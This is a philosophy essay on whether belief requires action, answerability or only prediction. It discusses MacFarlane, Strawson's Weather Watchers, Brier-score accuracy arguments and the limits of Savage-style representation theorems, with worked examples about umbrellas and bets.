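In *Belief: What Is It Good For?* (2023), John MacFarlane argues more directly for tying belief to giving reasons. He imagines Sam, whose lunch is on the far side of a shallow ditch with a narrow plank across it. Sam believes he will get across, and he crosses. If the same plank lay over a chasm a hundred metres deep, Sam would be just as sure of his balance and would still believe he would get across, but it would be foolish to try.

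MacFarlane assigns a utility of 1 to getting across to lunch, −1 to staying put or falling into the ditch, and −1000 to falling into the chasm. Sam's credence that he will get across is 0.99 in both cases.

$$EU(\text{cross the ditch}) = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

$$EU(\text{cross the chasm}) = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01$$

Since staying put is worth −1, Sam should cross the ditch, but he should skip lunch rather than cross the chasm. If his credence were 0.999, crossing the chasm would be worth about 0, and he should cross. The threshold is a credence of about 0.998. Credences and utilities can explain why he should cross in one case and not in the other, but his full belief that he will get across cannot, because it is the same throughout.

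Sam's new belief that a fall would be terrible does not explain why he won't cross, because he would believe that even if the plank had guardrails, and then he would cross. His decision depends on how likely he thinks he is to fall. If his view of that is just a credence, then credence explains his decision. If it is a full belief about a probability, Sam needs the concept of probability to have it. But crossing could be irrational even for someone who had never acquired that concept.

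Another reply is that Sam stops believing he will get across once he sees the drop. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a man who has assumed for years, on thin evidence, that his neighbour owns the house next door. When he thinks of buying it, he can no longer take that for granted. Brian Weatherson has defended an account on which a person can lose and regain a belief in this way, depending on whether the remaining doubt would affect any choice that matters. MacFarlane objects that credences and utilities would then entirely determine belief, and belief would explain nothing that they do not already explain.

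Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder argue that belief has a distinct role, which is to make decisions manageable. Someone choosing between the underground for 2 euros and a taxi for 25 normally ignores the chance of a strike or a lost ticket. MacFarlane asks how she knows when it is safe to ignore such things. He compares her to a parent who lets a teenager drive but has to watch the road as closely as if she were driving herself. This is one of his weaker objections, because whatever prompts someone to reconsider can be much cruder than the calculation it interrupts. For example, most people would reconsider after one look into the chasm.

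His better argument is that a full belief, unlike a credence, is incorrect if the proposition is false, however good the evidence was. If a belief were only a device for simplifying decisions, it is hard to see why it should be held to that standard. For example, someone who ignores the chance that a coin will land on its edge, in order to simplify a decision, is not proved wrong if it does.

Emotions also seem to require full belief. David Owens observes that someone can be ashamed that her ancestors were slaveholders and yet refuse a bet that would pay her a dollar if they were and cost her a hundred if they weren't. Her refusal makes sense if her credence is below about 0.99, but she could not be ashamed that they were slaveholders without believing that they were. Lara Buchak makes a similar point about blame.

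MacFarlane concludes that credence explains action, while belief reflects what a person would accept as a reason. He understands a reason as a fact that counts for or against something, so treating a proposition as a possible reason means taking it to be a fact, which is to believe it. Reasons can be strong or weak, but doubt does not make them weaker. Suppose someone means to wear a coat because it is cold out. If she comes to doubt that it is cold, she can no longer offer "it is cold" as even a weak reason, though she might say that it is probably cold.

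MacFarlane thinks people need reasons to act together, and could do without them if each person only had to act well alone. No one can match all her credences to someone else's, but the members of a hiring committee can agree to appoint a candidate because she is the best-rated teacher, even if they disagree about almost everything else. MacFarlane came to see this when PayPal's software blocked a transfer he was making and the person on the phone could not tell him why. The software may have been very accurate, but without a reason he had no idea what to change.

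The plank example counts against claim (a), that nothing is a belief unless it bears on action. If Sam's belief is true, crossing the chasm will get him his lunch, so on Stalnaker's definition he should be disposed to cross, but he isn't. The example doesn't undermine Ramsey's theory, which is about degrees of belief and predicts what Sam does. So MacFarlane's argument counts against (a) for full belief but not for credence. A weaker form of (a) could still be true of full belief, since the committee's belief about the candidate's ratings affects whom they appoint.

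Claim (b) is stronger. If the point of belief is to keep track of what one could offer others as a reason, then a believer must expect them to ask whether the reason is true and how she knows. But MacFarlane also concludes that only social reasoners have beliefs, and that does not follow from the main purpose of reasons. A hermit who has never met anyone might scratch a mark by a stream to remind herself that the water made her ill. Next spring she can treat the bad water as a reason to walk further, though she has forgotten the details. A short, definite message is useful to her in the same way as it is to the committee, even though she has nobody to share it with.

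### Dogs, infants and unspoken beliefs

MacFarlane accepts that a dog may have credences and act rationally on them, but he sees no basis for saying that it has beliefs, because it does not give or ask for reasons. A dog waiting by a cupboard would then be very confident that its food is inside without believing it. Brandom similarly distinguished a person who reports that something is red from a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it makes no claim because it does not grasp what follows from something being red.

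Infants show more clearly than dogs that the dispute is about more than the word "belief", because infants grow up to give reasons. A ten-month-old who lifts a cloth to reach a hidden toy cannot say why she expects it to be there. Three years later she can say "I saw you put it there". She seems to have learned to express something she already had, rather than to have acquired her first beliefs when she learned to give reasons. MacFarlane could reply that what she had before was a credence, but he would still need to explain why learning to defend an expectation should turn it into a different state of mind.

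Hieronymi says, more cautiously, that believing leaves "self-reflective, language-using creatures like us" answerable, which allows that other creatures may have beliefs without being answerable for them. Bilgrami can say that the infant has beliefs in the sense of dispositions but not in the sense of commitments. Both positions are easier to accept than MacFarlane's, but they support only a narrower claim than (b), that people who can give reasons must answer for what they believe.

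Beliefs that were never put into words are less of a problem for this view. Ziff observes that people form most of their beliefs passively. In Ziff's example, someone can say at once that the corkscrew is in the lower left drawer, though she may never have asked herself where it was. If her partner finds the drawer empty, he can fairly ask why she thought it was there, and "that's where we keep it" is the right kind of answer. Being answerable for a belief requires only that it would be fair to ask about it. The Muscovite who never showed his opinion of Stalin's terror also counts as a believer on this view, because he had reasons for that opinion, even if it would have been dangerous to give them.

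The woman who is anxious about her health is a harder case. If her friends asked why she thinks she may be ill, she would sincerely say that she doesn't think so. She can't defend the belief or withdraw it. Bilgrami can call it a disposition, but he also calls it a belief, and it explains why she keeps taking her pulse, so (b) is false in that sense of "belief".

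## The view that prediction is enough for belief

On the third view, the infant who expected to find a toy under the cloth already had a belief, and would have had one even if she could never reach for the toy or learn to explain why she expected it there.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has popularised a related idea, that a belief should "pay rent" in anticipated experience, meaning that it should lead the person who holds it to expect some experiences and rule out others. His first example is two men arguing about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One says yes, because the air vibrates, and the other says no, because nobody has a sensation of hearing. But if they had left a recorder beside the tree, both would expect to hear the same thing when they played it back, so they disagree only about the word "sound". Yudkowsky compares the men's expectations,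 whereas Peirce would have compared the rules of action their beliefs produced.

Many beliefs are not themselves expectations of an experience, but lead to one when combined with others. Suppose someone drops a bowling ball from a roof, believing that the building is 120 metres tall and that gravity accelerates falling things at 9.8 metres per second per second. The ball should then land after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 120}{9.8}} \approx 4.9 \text{ seconds}$$

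and she should expect to hear the crash a fraction of a second later. By contrast, a student might learn from her professor that a certain novelist is "retropositional", and that retropositional novelists display "alienated resublimation". She can repeat this in a quiz, but she doesn't expect anything in particular from the novels. Yudkowsky doubts that she has a belief about them at all.

This is good advice about which beliefs to keep, but it is too strict as a test of what counts as a belief. Someone who believes that Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head expects no experience that she wouldn't expect if she thought the number was odd, yet one of those beliefs is true and the other false. This example is compatible with the third view, which is only that expectation is enough for belief, not that every belief leads to an expectation. Supporting the third view requires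 a case of expectation without any readiness to act. People are poor examples because they act on so much of what they expect.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson invented a better example, the Weather Watchers. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground of their planet and fascinated by the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but no means of moving or speaking, and Strawson adds that they are not even disposed to behave in any way.

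Suppose one of them has often seen dark clouds come up from the west shortly before rain. It sees them again and expects rain, though it hopes for sun. When the sky clears, the creature is surprised and delighted. It is hard to deny that the creature believed it would rain, but on Stalnaker's definition it didn't, because it was not disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if rain were coming. If the creature did have this belief, then claim (a), that nothing is a belief unless it bears on action, is false.

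Much of the published debate about the Weather Watchers concerns desire. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts that the example defeats the view that wanting something is a disposition to act, but he finds little argument for Strawson's alternative, which ties wanting to pleasant and unpleasant experience. Döring and Eker defend the view that Roughley rejects, and *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) singles out the Weather Watchers as a counterexample that seems to have particularly bothered them. Belief ought to be an easier case for Strawson than desire, because expecting rain involves no wish to bring anything about, whereas wanting the sun to shine has at least some connection with trying to make it shine.

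Defenders of (a) can reply that the Weather Watchers have no beliefs, whatever Strawson says about them. Lewis's interpreter, who assigns beliefs that make sense of what someone does, would have no behaviour to work with. But he would still know what the Weather Watchers had seen and what surprised them, and Hedden's version of the theory already uses both kinds of information. Defenders might also argue that a creature that had never moved could not think of the clouds as distant objects, and would see only a changing display of colours. Human infants may need to move to learn about space, but that doesn't rule out a creature born with the idea of distant objects, perhaps because its ancestors walked about.

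The other main reply is that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, but never get a chance to exercise them. Perhaps a Weather Watcher is disposed to take shelter, and would do so if it had legs, just as Ramsey's arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it.

Strawson answers this reply with a rule that Milligan (2007) accepts in *Whimsical Desires*. The conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. In Milligan's example, he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals as his body would also applaud if someone first organised it into a person like him, but nobody would say that the heap is disposed to applaud. A paralysed person, by contrast, is still an agent, and she is frustrated partly because her dispositions to act lead to no actions.

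A Weather Watcher has a mind, unlike the heap, but it differs from the paralysed person in having no intentions that its body fails to carry out. Legs alone would therefore not get it under a tree. It would also need the ability to decide to move and to control the legs, which would make it an agent, so Strawson's rule seems to apply.

One could still say that the creature is disposed to *acquire* a disposition to take shelter. According to Milligan, Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) treats the difference between this and already having the disposition as a quibble. Milligan thinks the difference matters a great deal when people judge character, because a man who is disposed to murder is wicked, whereas one who could acquire that disposition is at worst morally weak.

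Smith's point is more persuasive about belief than about character. If a Weather Watcher became an agent, its expectation of rain could guide it to shelter without its learning anything more about the weather. The heap of chemicals contains nothing comparable. A defender of (a) might therefore say that a belief is a state that would guide action if its owner were able to act. But this gives up most of what (a) claims, because any good forecast, including a weather station's, would guide action if someone connected it to an agent with suitable wants.

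Milligan's addition to Strawson's rule would weaken (a) further, but it is too strict. He says the triggering conditions also cannot include changes in what someone thinks desirable or in her beliefs about how to get what she wants. Otherwise Gandhi would have had a disposition to mass murder, triggered if he came to think it desirable. But a woman might believe her back gate is unlocked and have no use for it. If she found the front door on fire, she would leave by the gate. On Milligan's rule she isn't already disposed to do so, since the fire changes her beliefs about how to get out. Ordinary beliefs affect action in this way all the time, so a defender of (a) has good reason to reject the addition, and Strawson's rule does not depend on it.

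A third option is to count thinking as a kind of acting. Strawson's claim was about outward behaviour, and a Weather Watcher can still infer from the coming rain that there will be puddles. Many philosophers hold that a believer must at least be disposed to use what she believes as a premise in reasoning, although Wimmer (2021) rejects even that requirement. Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, includes dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences alongside dispositions to behave. A Weather Watcher that expects rain would have many of these, such as a disposition to feel surprise if the sky clears. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject this account for other reasons. But even if it is right, it makes belief a readiness for inference and surprise, which is very different from Bain's readiness to walk out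 on the ice.

The Weather Watchers are therefore good evidence against (a), but much weaker evidence that prediction is *enough* for belief, because they also see clouds and hope for sun. Strawson holds that only beings capable of experience have mental properties. He describes a simple machine that sorts shapes using two holes, sized so that round pieces fall only through the round one and square pieces only through the square one. People sort shapes too, but he doesn't think the machine has a mind, and he would say the same of a far more sophisticated machine if it had no experiences. He admits that this is an intuition and not an argument. Even so, anyone who relies on his example still needs an argument that a weather station has beliefs too.

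### Accuracy without bets

If a belief need not guide action, there might seem to be nothing wrong with inconsistent credences. Suppose a Weather Watcher has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. These credences are incoherent, meaning they break the laws of probability, which require the two to add up to 1. The traditional objection to incoherence involves betting. Someone with these credences should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it stays dry. She would pay £1.20 for two tickets that are certain to bring in only £1. But Weather Watchers can't buy tickets, so they can't lose money this way.

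In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published a defence of coherence that does not mention bets. He assumed that credences should be accurate, that is, close to the truth, and asked whether incoherent credences necessarily do worse than they could. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a credence by its distance from the truth. For a credence $c$ in one proposition, the penalty is

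$$(v - c)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The score for several credences is the sum of their penalties, so a lower score is better.

If it rains, the Weather Watcher's two credences score

$$(1 - 0.6)^2 + (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$$

If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is again 0.52. A credence of 0.5 in each would have scored $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$ in either case. So the second pair of credences is more accurate whether or not it rains, and we can know this in advance. Decision theorists say that the second pair *dominates* the first.

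The same repair works for any two credences in a proposition and its denial that don't add up to 1. If they add up to $1 + e$, subtracting $e/2$ from each lowers the score by $e^2/2$ whether or not the proposition is true. Here $e$ is 0.2, so the improvement is 0.02. Credences that add up to 1 can't be improved this way. If one plots the pair (credence in rain, credence in no rain), the truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and coherent credences lie on the straight line between those points. Any move from a point on that line leads further from at least one end. Joyce proved a general version of the result for larger sets of propositions.

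Richard Pettigrew has built a wider theory on this approach, called accuracy-first epistemology. In *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016) he treats accuracy as the only fundamental good for credences, and tries to derive other rules from it, including the rule for changing credences in response to evidence. If this succeeds, a Weather Watcher has every reason that a gambler has to keep its credences in order. (The argument assumes that having a credence doesn't affect whether it is accurate, which can fail for beliefs about one's own future conduct.)

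The argument depends on how one measures distance from the truth. Patrick Maher objected that the unsquared distance between $v$ and $c$ looks just as natural. On that measure the coherent credences lose their advantage, because they score $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ and the incoherent ones score $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$.

Plain distance is a poor choice of penalty because it can give people a reason to become certain without new evidence. Someone whose only credence is 0.6 in rain would expect a penalty of $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, but only $0.4 \times 1 = 0.40$ if she raised her credence to 1. On the Brier score, she would expect a penalty of 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.40 at 1. A scoring rule is called proper if a coherent person never expects a lower penalty from changing her credences without new evidence. The Brier score is one of many proper rules, and Joel Predd and colleagues showed in 2009 that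 the dominance result holds for a broad class of them. Someone who doubts that credences should be coherent may object that requiring a proper rule already favours coherent credences. The objection has some force, but a measure on which people should become certain on weak evidence is a poor measure of accuracy anyway.

Accuracy-first epistemology supplies a standard for credences that a believer could meet without ever acting, but it assumes that there is a believer and doesn't explain which things have credences. One can compute a Brier score for a weather station, for the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next word, or even for a number written on a slip of paper, which has no beliefs.

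### The decisions behind a score

Some philosophers suspect that the Brier score implicitly depends on action. Their evidence is Mark Schervish's 1989 proof that, under some technical conditions, a proper scoring rule is a weighted average of a person's losses over simple decisions with two options. Ben Levinstein later used this result in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017).

Each decision is whether to take a precaution against rain. Taking it on a day that stays dry costs $t$, and failing to take it on a day when it rains costs $1 - t$. The other two outcomes cost nothing. With a credence of $c$ in rain, the expected loss is

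$$(1-c)\,t \ \text{ with the precaution}, \qquad c\,(1-t) \ \text{ without it}$$

so one should take the precaution if $c$ is greater than $t$. The walker with the umbrella faced a decision of this kind. Carrying it on a dry day and leaving it at home on a wet one would each have cost her 5 units of utility, which puts the threshold $t$ at 0.5. Throwing a sheet over some garden furniture has a low threshold, because it hardly matters if the sheet turns out to be unnecessary, while cancelling a village fair has a high one.

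Now suppose the person faces decisions with every threshold between 0 and 1, all weighted equally. If it rains, she will have made a mistake wherever $t$ was higher than $c$. If it stays dry, she will have made one wherever $t$ was lower than $c$. With a weight of 2 on each threshold, her losses are

$$\int_c^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-c)^2 \ \text{ if it rains}, \qquad \int_0^c 2t\,dt = c^2 \ \text{ if it stays dry}$$

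which is exactly the Brier penalty. For a credence of 0.6 it comes to 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't.

Other weights give other scores, such as the logarithmic score, which weights each threshold $t$ by $1/(t(1-t))$ and gives a penalty of $-\ln c$ when it rains. This score gives much more importance to decisions with thresholds near 0 or 1, such as whether to evacuate a valley because of a slight risk of flooding. Levinstein concludes that the right score for a practically rational person depends on the sorts of decisions that person expects to face.

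Joyce's argument also looks different in these terms. Take a decision with a threshold of 0.55, and suppose there is a matching precaution against dry weather. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain takes both precautions, and one of them is bound to be wasted, which costs 0.55. Someone with credences of 0.5 takes neither, and is bound to need one of them, which costs only 0.45. Only thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6 make any difference, and adding up the differences gives

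$$\int_{0.5}^{0.6} 2\,\big(t - (1-t)\big)\,dt = 0.02$$

This is the gap between 0.52 and 0.50. Taking both precautions is the same mistake as buying both betting tickets, so the defence of coherence without bets depends more on betting than it first appears to.

This undermines the idea that accuracy and practical success are unrelated standards, but it does not show that accuracy matters only because of decisions. With suitable tariffs, the distance between two towns could be expressed as an average of taxi fares, but the towns would be just as far apart without taxis. Similarly, a Weather Watcher never decides anything, but its credences still have a Brier score. A pragmatist can correctly say that the score measures how well those credences would serve someone who had to act on them, but this is again a claim about a possible user of the forecast, not about the believer.

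The pragmatist better explains how people who act can choose a score for judging forecasts. Someone who cares only about accuracy has to choose among many proper scores, which can rank two forecasters differently over the same season. A farmer and a flood warden can each choose a score based on the decisions they have to make.

### Whether factual claims rest on norms

The Weather Watchers suggest that belief doesn't require action. Jessica Taylor, who writes on decision theory and the theory of knowledge, has argued that belief does require norms, because every "is" claim depends on at least one "ought" claim. In reply to critics, she limited this argument to reflective agents who can justify their claims. If she is right, a justified prediction would already involve some commitment, which casts doubt on claim (d), that prediction alone supplies no commitment.

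Taylor's main example is a plate on a desk. Someone who asks herself why she believes the plate is there will answer that she can see it, and that her eyes and brain are working properly. Working properly means doing what they ought to do, which is to give her accurate information. If a belief depends on the person doing something well, such as checking a proof, she is relying on herself to do it, much as she relies on a fork to pick up food. Taylor thinks it would be inconsistent for her to rely on herself in this way while rejecting the idea that she ought to do it well.

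Several readers objected that having beliefs doesn't require accepting norms or thinking about what one's senses are for. Cats find their way around furniture without thinking about what eyes are for, and people had beliefs about plates long before anyone knew of the visual cortex. A computer program can prove theorems of arithmetic without accepting any norms. Taylor replied that cats are not reflective in the relevant way, and that calling the program's output "claims" already treats it as something that could malfunction. She added that a mathematician who relies on the program must follow norms to be justified in trusting it. She is right about the mathematician, but this places the norms in the user of a prediction, not in whatever produces it.

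Taylor also defended the link between belief and self-trust with a point about probability. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that there is a plate on the desk, and thinks that her eyes would report a plate whether or not one was there. Their report should then leave her credence at 0.5. If she thinks they always report a plate that is there, and report one that isn't there only 1 per cent of the time, her credence should rise to

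$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.99$$

So a person cannot coherently trust her eyes while thinking that they would show her the same thing whatever was in front of them. One critic answered that this applies only to people who have beliefs about their eyes, and most animals don't. A simpler problem is that the calculation requires only a belief about how often her eyes are right, which is another "is" claim and contains no "ought".

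The example of the proof is better. A mathematician can't check a proof without trying to read the symbols correctly and follow every step. If she only runs her eyes down the page while thinking about something else, she hasn't checked it and isn't justified in saying that it is sound. Her factual claim depends on a practical commitment because it depends on an inquiry that she had to carry out with some care. But much of what people believe doesn't come from inquiry. A Weather Watcher that sees dark clouds and expects rain hasn't undertaken anything that it could have done carelessly.

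Taylor tried to extend the argument from checking proofs to honesty. A mathematician who got false theorems into the journals could no longer trust the journals, and Taylor thought this was reason enough not to do it. Taylor added that if earlier mathematicians reasoned as this mathematician does, her decision to cheat would be evidence that they cheated too, which would cast doubt on what she has learned from them. One reader found it contrived to assume that people reason so much alike. The same reader pointed out that false theorems are unusually easy to catch, so fear of corrupting the literature should restrain mathematicians less than other researchers. If that fear were what kept people honest, mathematics would have more fraud than other fields, but it appears to have less.

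Even where Taylor's norms apply, they are weaker than the ones that make a believer answerable. She explains that accepting "I should do this", in her sense, means having the action as a kind of set point, like the temperature set on a thermostat. One of her readers gave the example of a kettle, which ought to switch itself off when the water boils. If it doesn't, its owner may repair it or throw it away, but she can't ask it for its reasons. A predictor could meet or miss standards of this kind without being answerable for any of its forecasts, so Taylor's argument gives little support to claim (b), that nothing is a belief unless its holder must answer for it.

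## How far choices fix what an agent believes

A Weather Watcher never chooses anything, so nobody could work out its credences from its conduct. People do make choices, and many decision theorists have held that a person's choices, if orderly enough, determine exactly how confident she is. Their main support is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. Ramsey sketched one in 1926, and Leonard Savage published the best-known one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

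Savage separated what an agent is unsure about from what she cares about. A *state* is a way the world might be, such as rain or dry weather. An *outcome* is something that might happen to her, and an *act* gives her some outcome in each state. She ranks every possible act, and her ranking has to meet conditions of which the main ones are these:

- She can compare any two acts, and if she prefers one to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
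- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she does so whatever the state.
- If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads, she would do so for any other prize too.
- She prefers at least one act to another.
- She can divide the states into pieces so small that changing the outcome in any one piece would not reverse a preference.

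Savage derived from such a ranking credences that obey the laws of probability, and utilities on which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Suppose a walker would rather bet on rain than on 614 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses, but would rather bet on 615 of them than on rain, all for the same prize. If she thinks the sequences are equally likely, her credence in rain is between 614/1024 and 615/1024, or about 0.6. More tosses would narrow the range.

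People often break these conditions. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to imagine a draw from a hundred tickets. They could have a million for certain, or a gamble that paid nothing on one ticket, five million on ten tickets and a million on the other 89. Many take the certain million. If the 89 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a million on eleven tickets and five million on ten of them. Many of the same people then choose the chance at five million. In both choices, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes, so by Savage's second condition nobody should switch.

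In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) cite such results as evidence that people don't maximise expected utility. They also observe that many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

Even if someone's choices met all of Savage's conditions, they would not fully reveal her credences. Savage's calculation also assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and his conditions don't guarantee this. For example, they require her to prefer a larger prize to a smaller one whatever the weather, but she could still care much more about the difference when it is sunny.

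In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey drops the division between states and outcomes and gives every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts, both a credence and a utility. The same preferences usually fit many sets of credences, because one can raise the agent's credences in propositions she likes, lower her credences in those she dislikes and adjust her utilities to compensate. The exception is when her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

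### Two walkers who always choose alike

Nora and Ines are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. Nora's credence in rain is 0.5, and Ines's is 0.8. Ines's utilities are Nora's multiplied by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 if it stays dry.

| | Nora, rain | Nora, dry | Ines, rain | Ines, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Leave it | 2 | 8 | 1.25 | 20 |

For Nora,

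$$EU(\text{take}) = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4, \qquad EU(\text{leave}) = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 8 = 5$$

and for Ines,

$$EU(\text{take}) = 0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 4, \qquad EU(\text{leave}) = 0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.2 \times 20 = 5$$

Both leave the umbrella at home, although Ines thinks it will probably rain. She leaves it because she cares much more about how a walk goes on a dry day.

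They would agree about any other choice that depended on the weather, because the changes in credence and utility cancel out. In general, let $p(s)$ be an agent's credence in state $s$, and $u(s,o)$ the utility of outcome $o$ in that state. Choose any other credences $q(s)$ that are above zero in the same states, and set

$$v(s,o) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,o)$$

Then $q(s)\,v(s,o) = p(s)\,u(s,o)$ for every state and outcome, so every act keeps its expected utility. Adding a different constant to the utilities in each state changes every act's expected utility by the same amount, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

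Watching how Nora and Ines respond to evidence would not help either. Suppose they both see dark clouds, which they think are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Nora's credence in rain rises to 0.75 and Ines's to about 0.92, and both go back for their umbrellas.

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind wrote about preferences of this kind in 1983. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2016, first published in 1990) shows that equivalent descriptions of an agent can treat different acts as having the same value whatever happens. Suppose a pound will buy one crown if the government wins an election and four crowns if it loses, and that a voter is indifferent between getting a pound if it wins and a pound if it loses. If pounds are worth the same to her either way, her credence in a win is 0.5. But she must also be indifferent between one crown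 if it wins and four crowns if it loses, since each will buy a pound. If crowns are worth the same to her either way, her credence in a win is 0.8. Her choices don't show which currency to use in working out her credence.

Schervish and colleagues also prove, in a theorem similar to one of Karni's from 1985, that a richer set of choices would settle what an agent believes. They introduce hypothetical acts in which an experiment determines both the prize and the state. Suppose a wheel makes it rain with a chance of 0.8 and keeps it dry otherwise. Because the wheel determines the weather, Nora's own opinion about rain no longer matters. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 to her and leaving it is worth $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 8 = 3.2$, so she takes it. Ines, whose credence was already 0.8, still leaves hers at home.

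Nobody has such a wheel, so an observer would have to ask the two women what they would do if one existed. He could use a real forecast of 80 per cent instead, but this would distinguish the women only if both trusted the forecast completely, and whether they do is itself a question about their credences.

### Whether the description is true of the agent

Meacham and Weisberg argue that we would learn little about people's minds from a representation theorem even if it picked out a single description. One can describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but the machine is not a human teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, is hit on the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences among acts stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he goes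 on protecting her. Because his preferences have not changed, Savage's theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe his state of mind.

Someone who thinks belief is a readiness to act will reply that this story is impossible, because a man who keeps protecting Adler does not want her in danger. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply relies on a claim about how belief, desire and preference are connected, which the theorem can't establish. If the claim is about human psychology, it needs evidence, and people's actual choices count against it. If it is a definition, it might not define what we ordinarily call belief.

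The argument works against anyone who appeals to the theorem alone. It is less effective against Stalnaker or Lewis, who had other reasons for connecting belief with action. The Holmes story also doesn't show that the connection could fail in every case. If someone's beliefs and desires never had anything to do with what he did, it would be hard to say what made them beliefs and desires.

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda drew a different conclusion. He pointed out that the same preferences fit degrees of belief that are not probabilities at all, as long as one also changes the rule for turning beliefs into choices. Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which each credence $p$ below 1 becomes

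$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - 2$$

so a credence of 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.8 becomes 3. An agent with these new numbers could make all her old choices by converting them back to probabilities before calculating. Zynda proposed that only what all such descriptions have in common is real. That leaves facts such as "she thinks rain is more likely than snow", but not how much more likely she thinks it is.

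Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of the difference between credences matters. Someone deciding whether to stake a prize on $2 + 2 = 4$ or on George W. Bush being an alien would answer at once. If the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, she would have to think for a moment, presumably because the two credences are so close. On Zynda's view it would also make no sense to say that one person is more confident of something than another is, which makes it hard to explain why one agrees to it and the other doesn't.

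A milder response is to treat $f$ as a change of scale, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Someone who knows the formula can recover every credence, so no information about the believer has gone missing. But the difference between Nora and Ines is not a difference of scale. Ines would be more surprised than Nora by a dry afternoon. If it rained on exactly half of such days, Nora's credence of 0.5 would earn an average Brier penalty of 0.25, and Ines's credence of 0.8 would earn

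$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8)^2 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.8)^2 = 0.34$$

Nora is the better forecaster, although nobody could tell from their choices about the weather.

### Preferring the simpler utilities

Defenders of Savage can reply that an observer should choose the simplest description that fits. If a walker behaves like Nora and Ines, it is simpler to suppose that an umbrella is worth the same to her in any weather than that its value quadruples in sunshine. Scientists often choose among theories this way. Lewis thought that interpreters should prefer more natural meanings to less natural ones, and one could extend this to utilities.

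This is sensible advice for an observer who knows nothing else about the walker. But the simplest utilities are sometimes wrong. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving. Money would mean little to him if she died, so he would rather win a prize if she survives than if a coin lands heads.

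Suppose that £100 would add 10 to his utility if she lived and 2.5 if she died. A bet that pays £100 if she lives is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ to him. A lottery ticket with a chance $x$ of winning £100 is worth

$$x\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2.5) = 6.25x$$

so he is indifferent between them when $x$ is 0.8. An observer who assumed that £100 was worth the same to him in either case would conclude that he was 80 per cent confident of her survival. Anyone who had heard the surgeon give even odds and had seen the husband's face would know better.

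"£100 and a living wife" and "£100 and a dead wife" are different outcomes, but treating them as such in Savage's method requires offering the husband an act that gives him £100 and a living wife even if she dies. It is hard to know how he should evaluate that act.

An interpreter could still work out what the husband believes by considering his evidence and feelings as well as his bets, as Hedden recommends. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that representation theorems don't show that the probabilities they produce are the agent's degrees of belief. He instead starts from credences that Joyce's accuracy argument supports and works out from them what the agent should prefer.

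### The monk who wants nothing

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) took the separation of belief from preference further. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences but still has credences. He sees clouds over the monastery and thinks it will probably rain, but he doesn't mind whether it does or whether he gets wet.

Savage's theorem doesn't apply to a monk who doesn't prefer any act to any other. Ramsey's method, which measures a credence as a ratio of two differences in utility, gives 0/0 for him, which is undefined. If credence consisted only of preferences, a monk who was nearly certain of rain would not differ in credence from one who was nearly certain of sun.

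The usual reply is that the monk still has dispositions to prefer. If he came to want dry robes, he would take an umbrella, whereas a monk who expected sun and came to want the same thing would not. This reply works better for the monk than for the Weather Watchers, because the monk is already an agent, or at least can walk to the door and pick up an umbrella.

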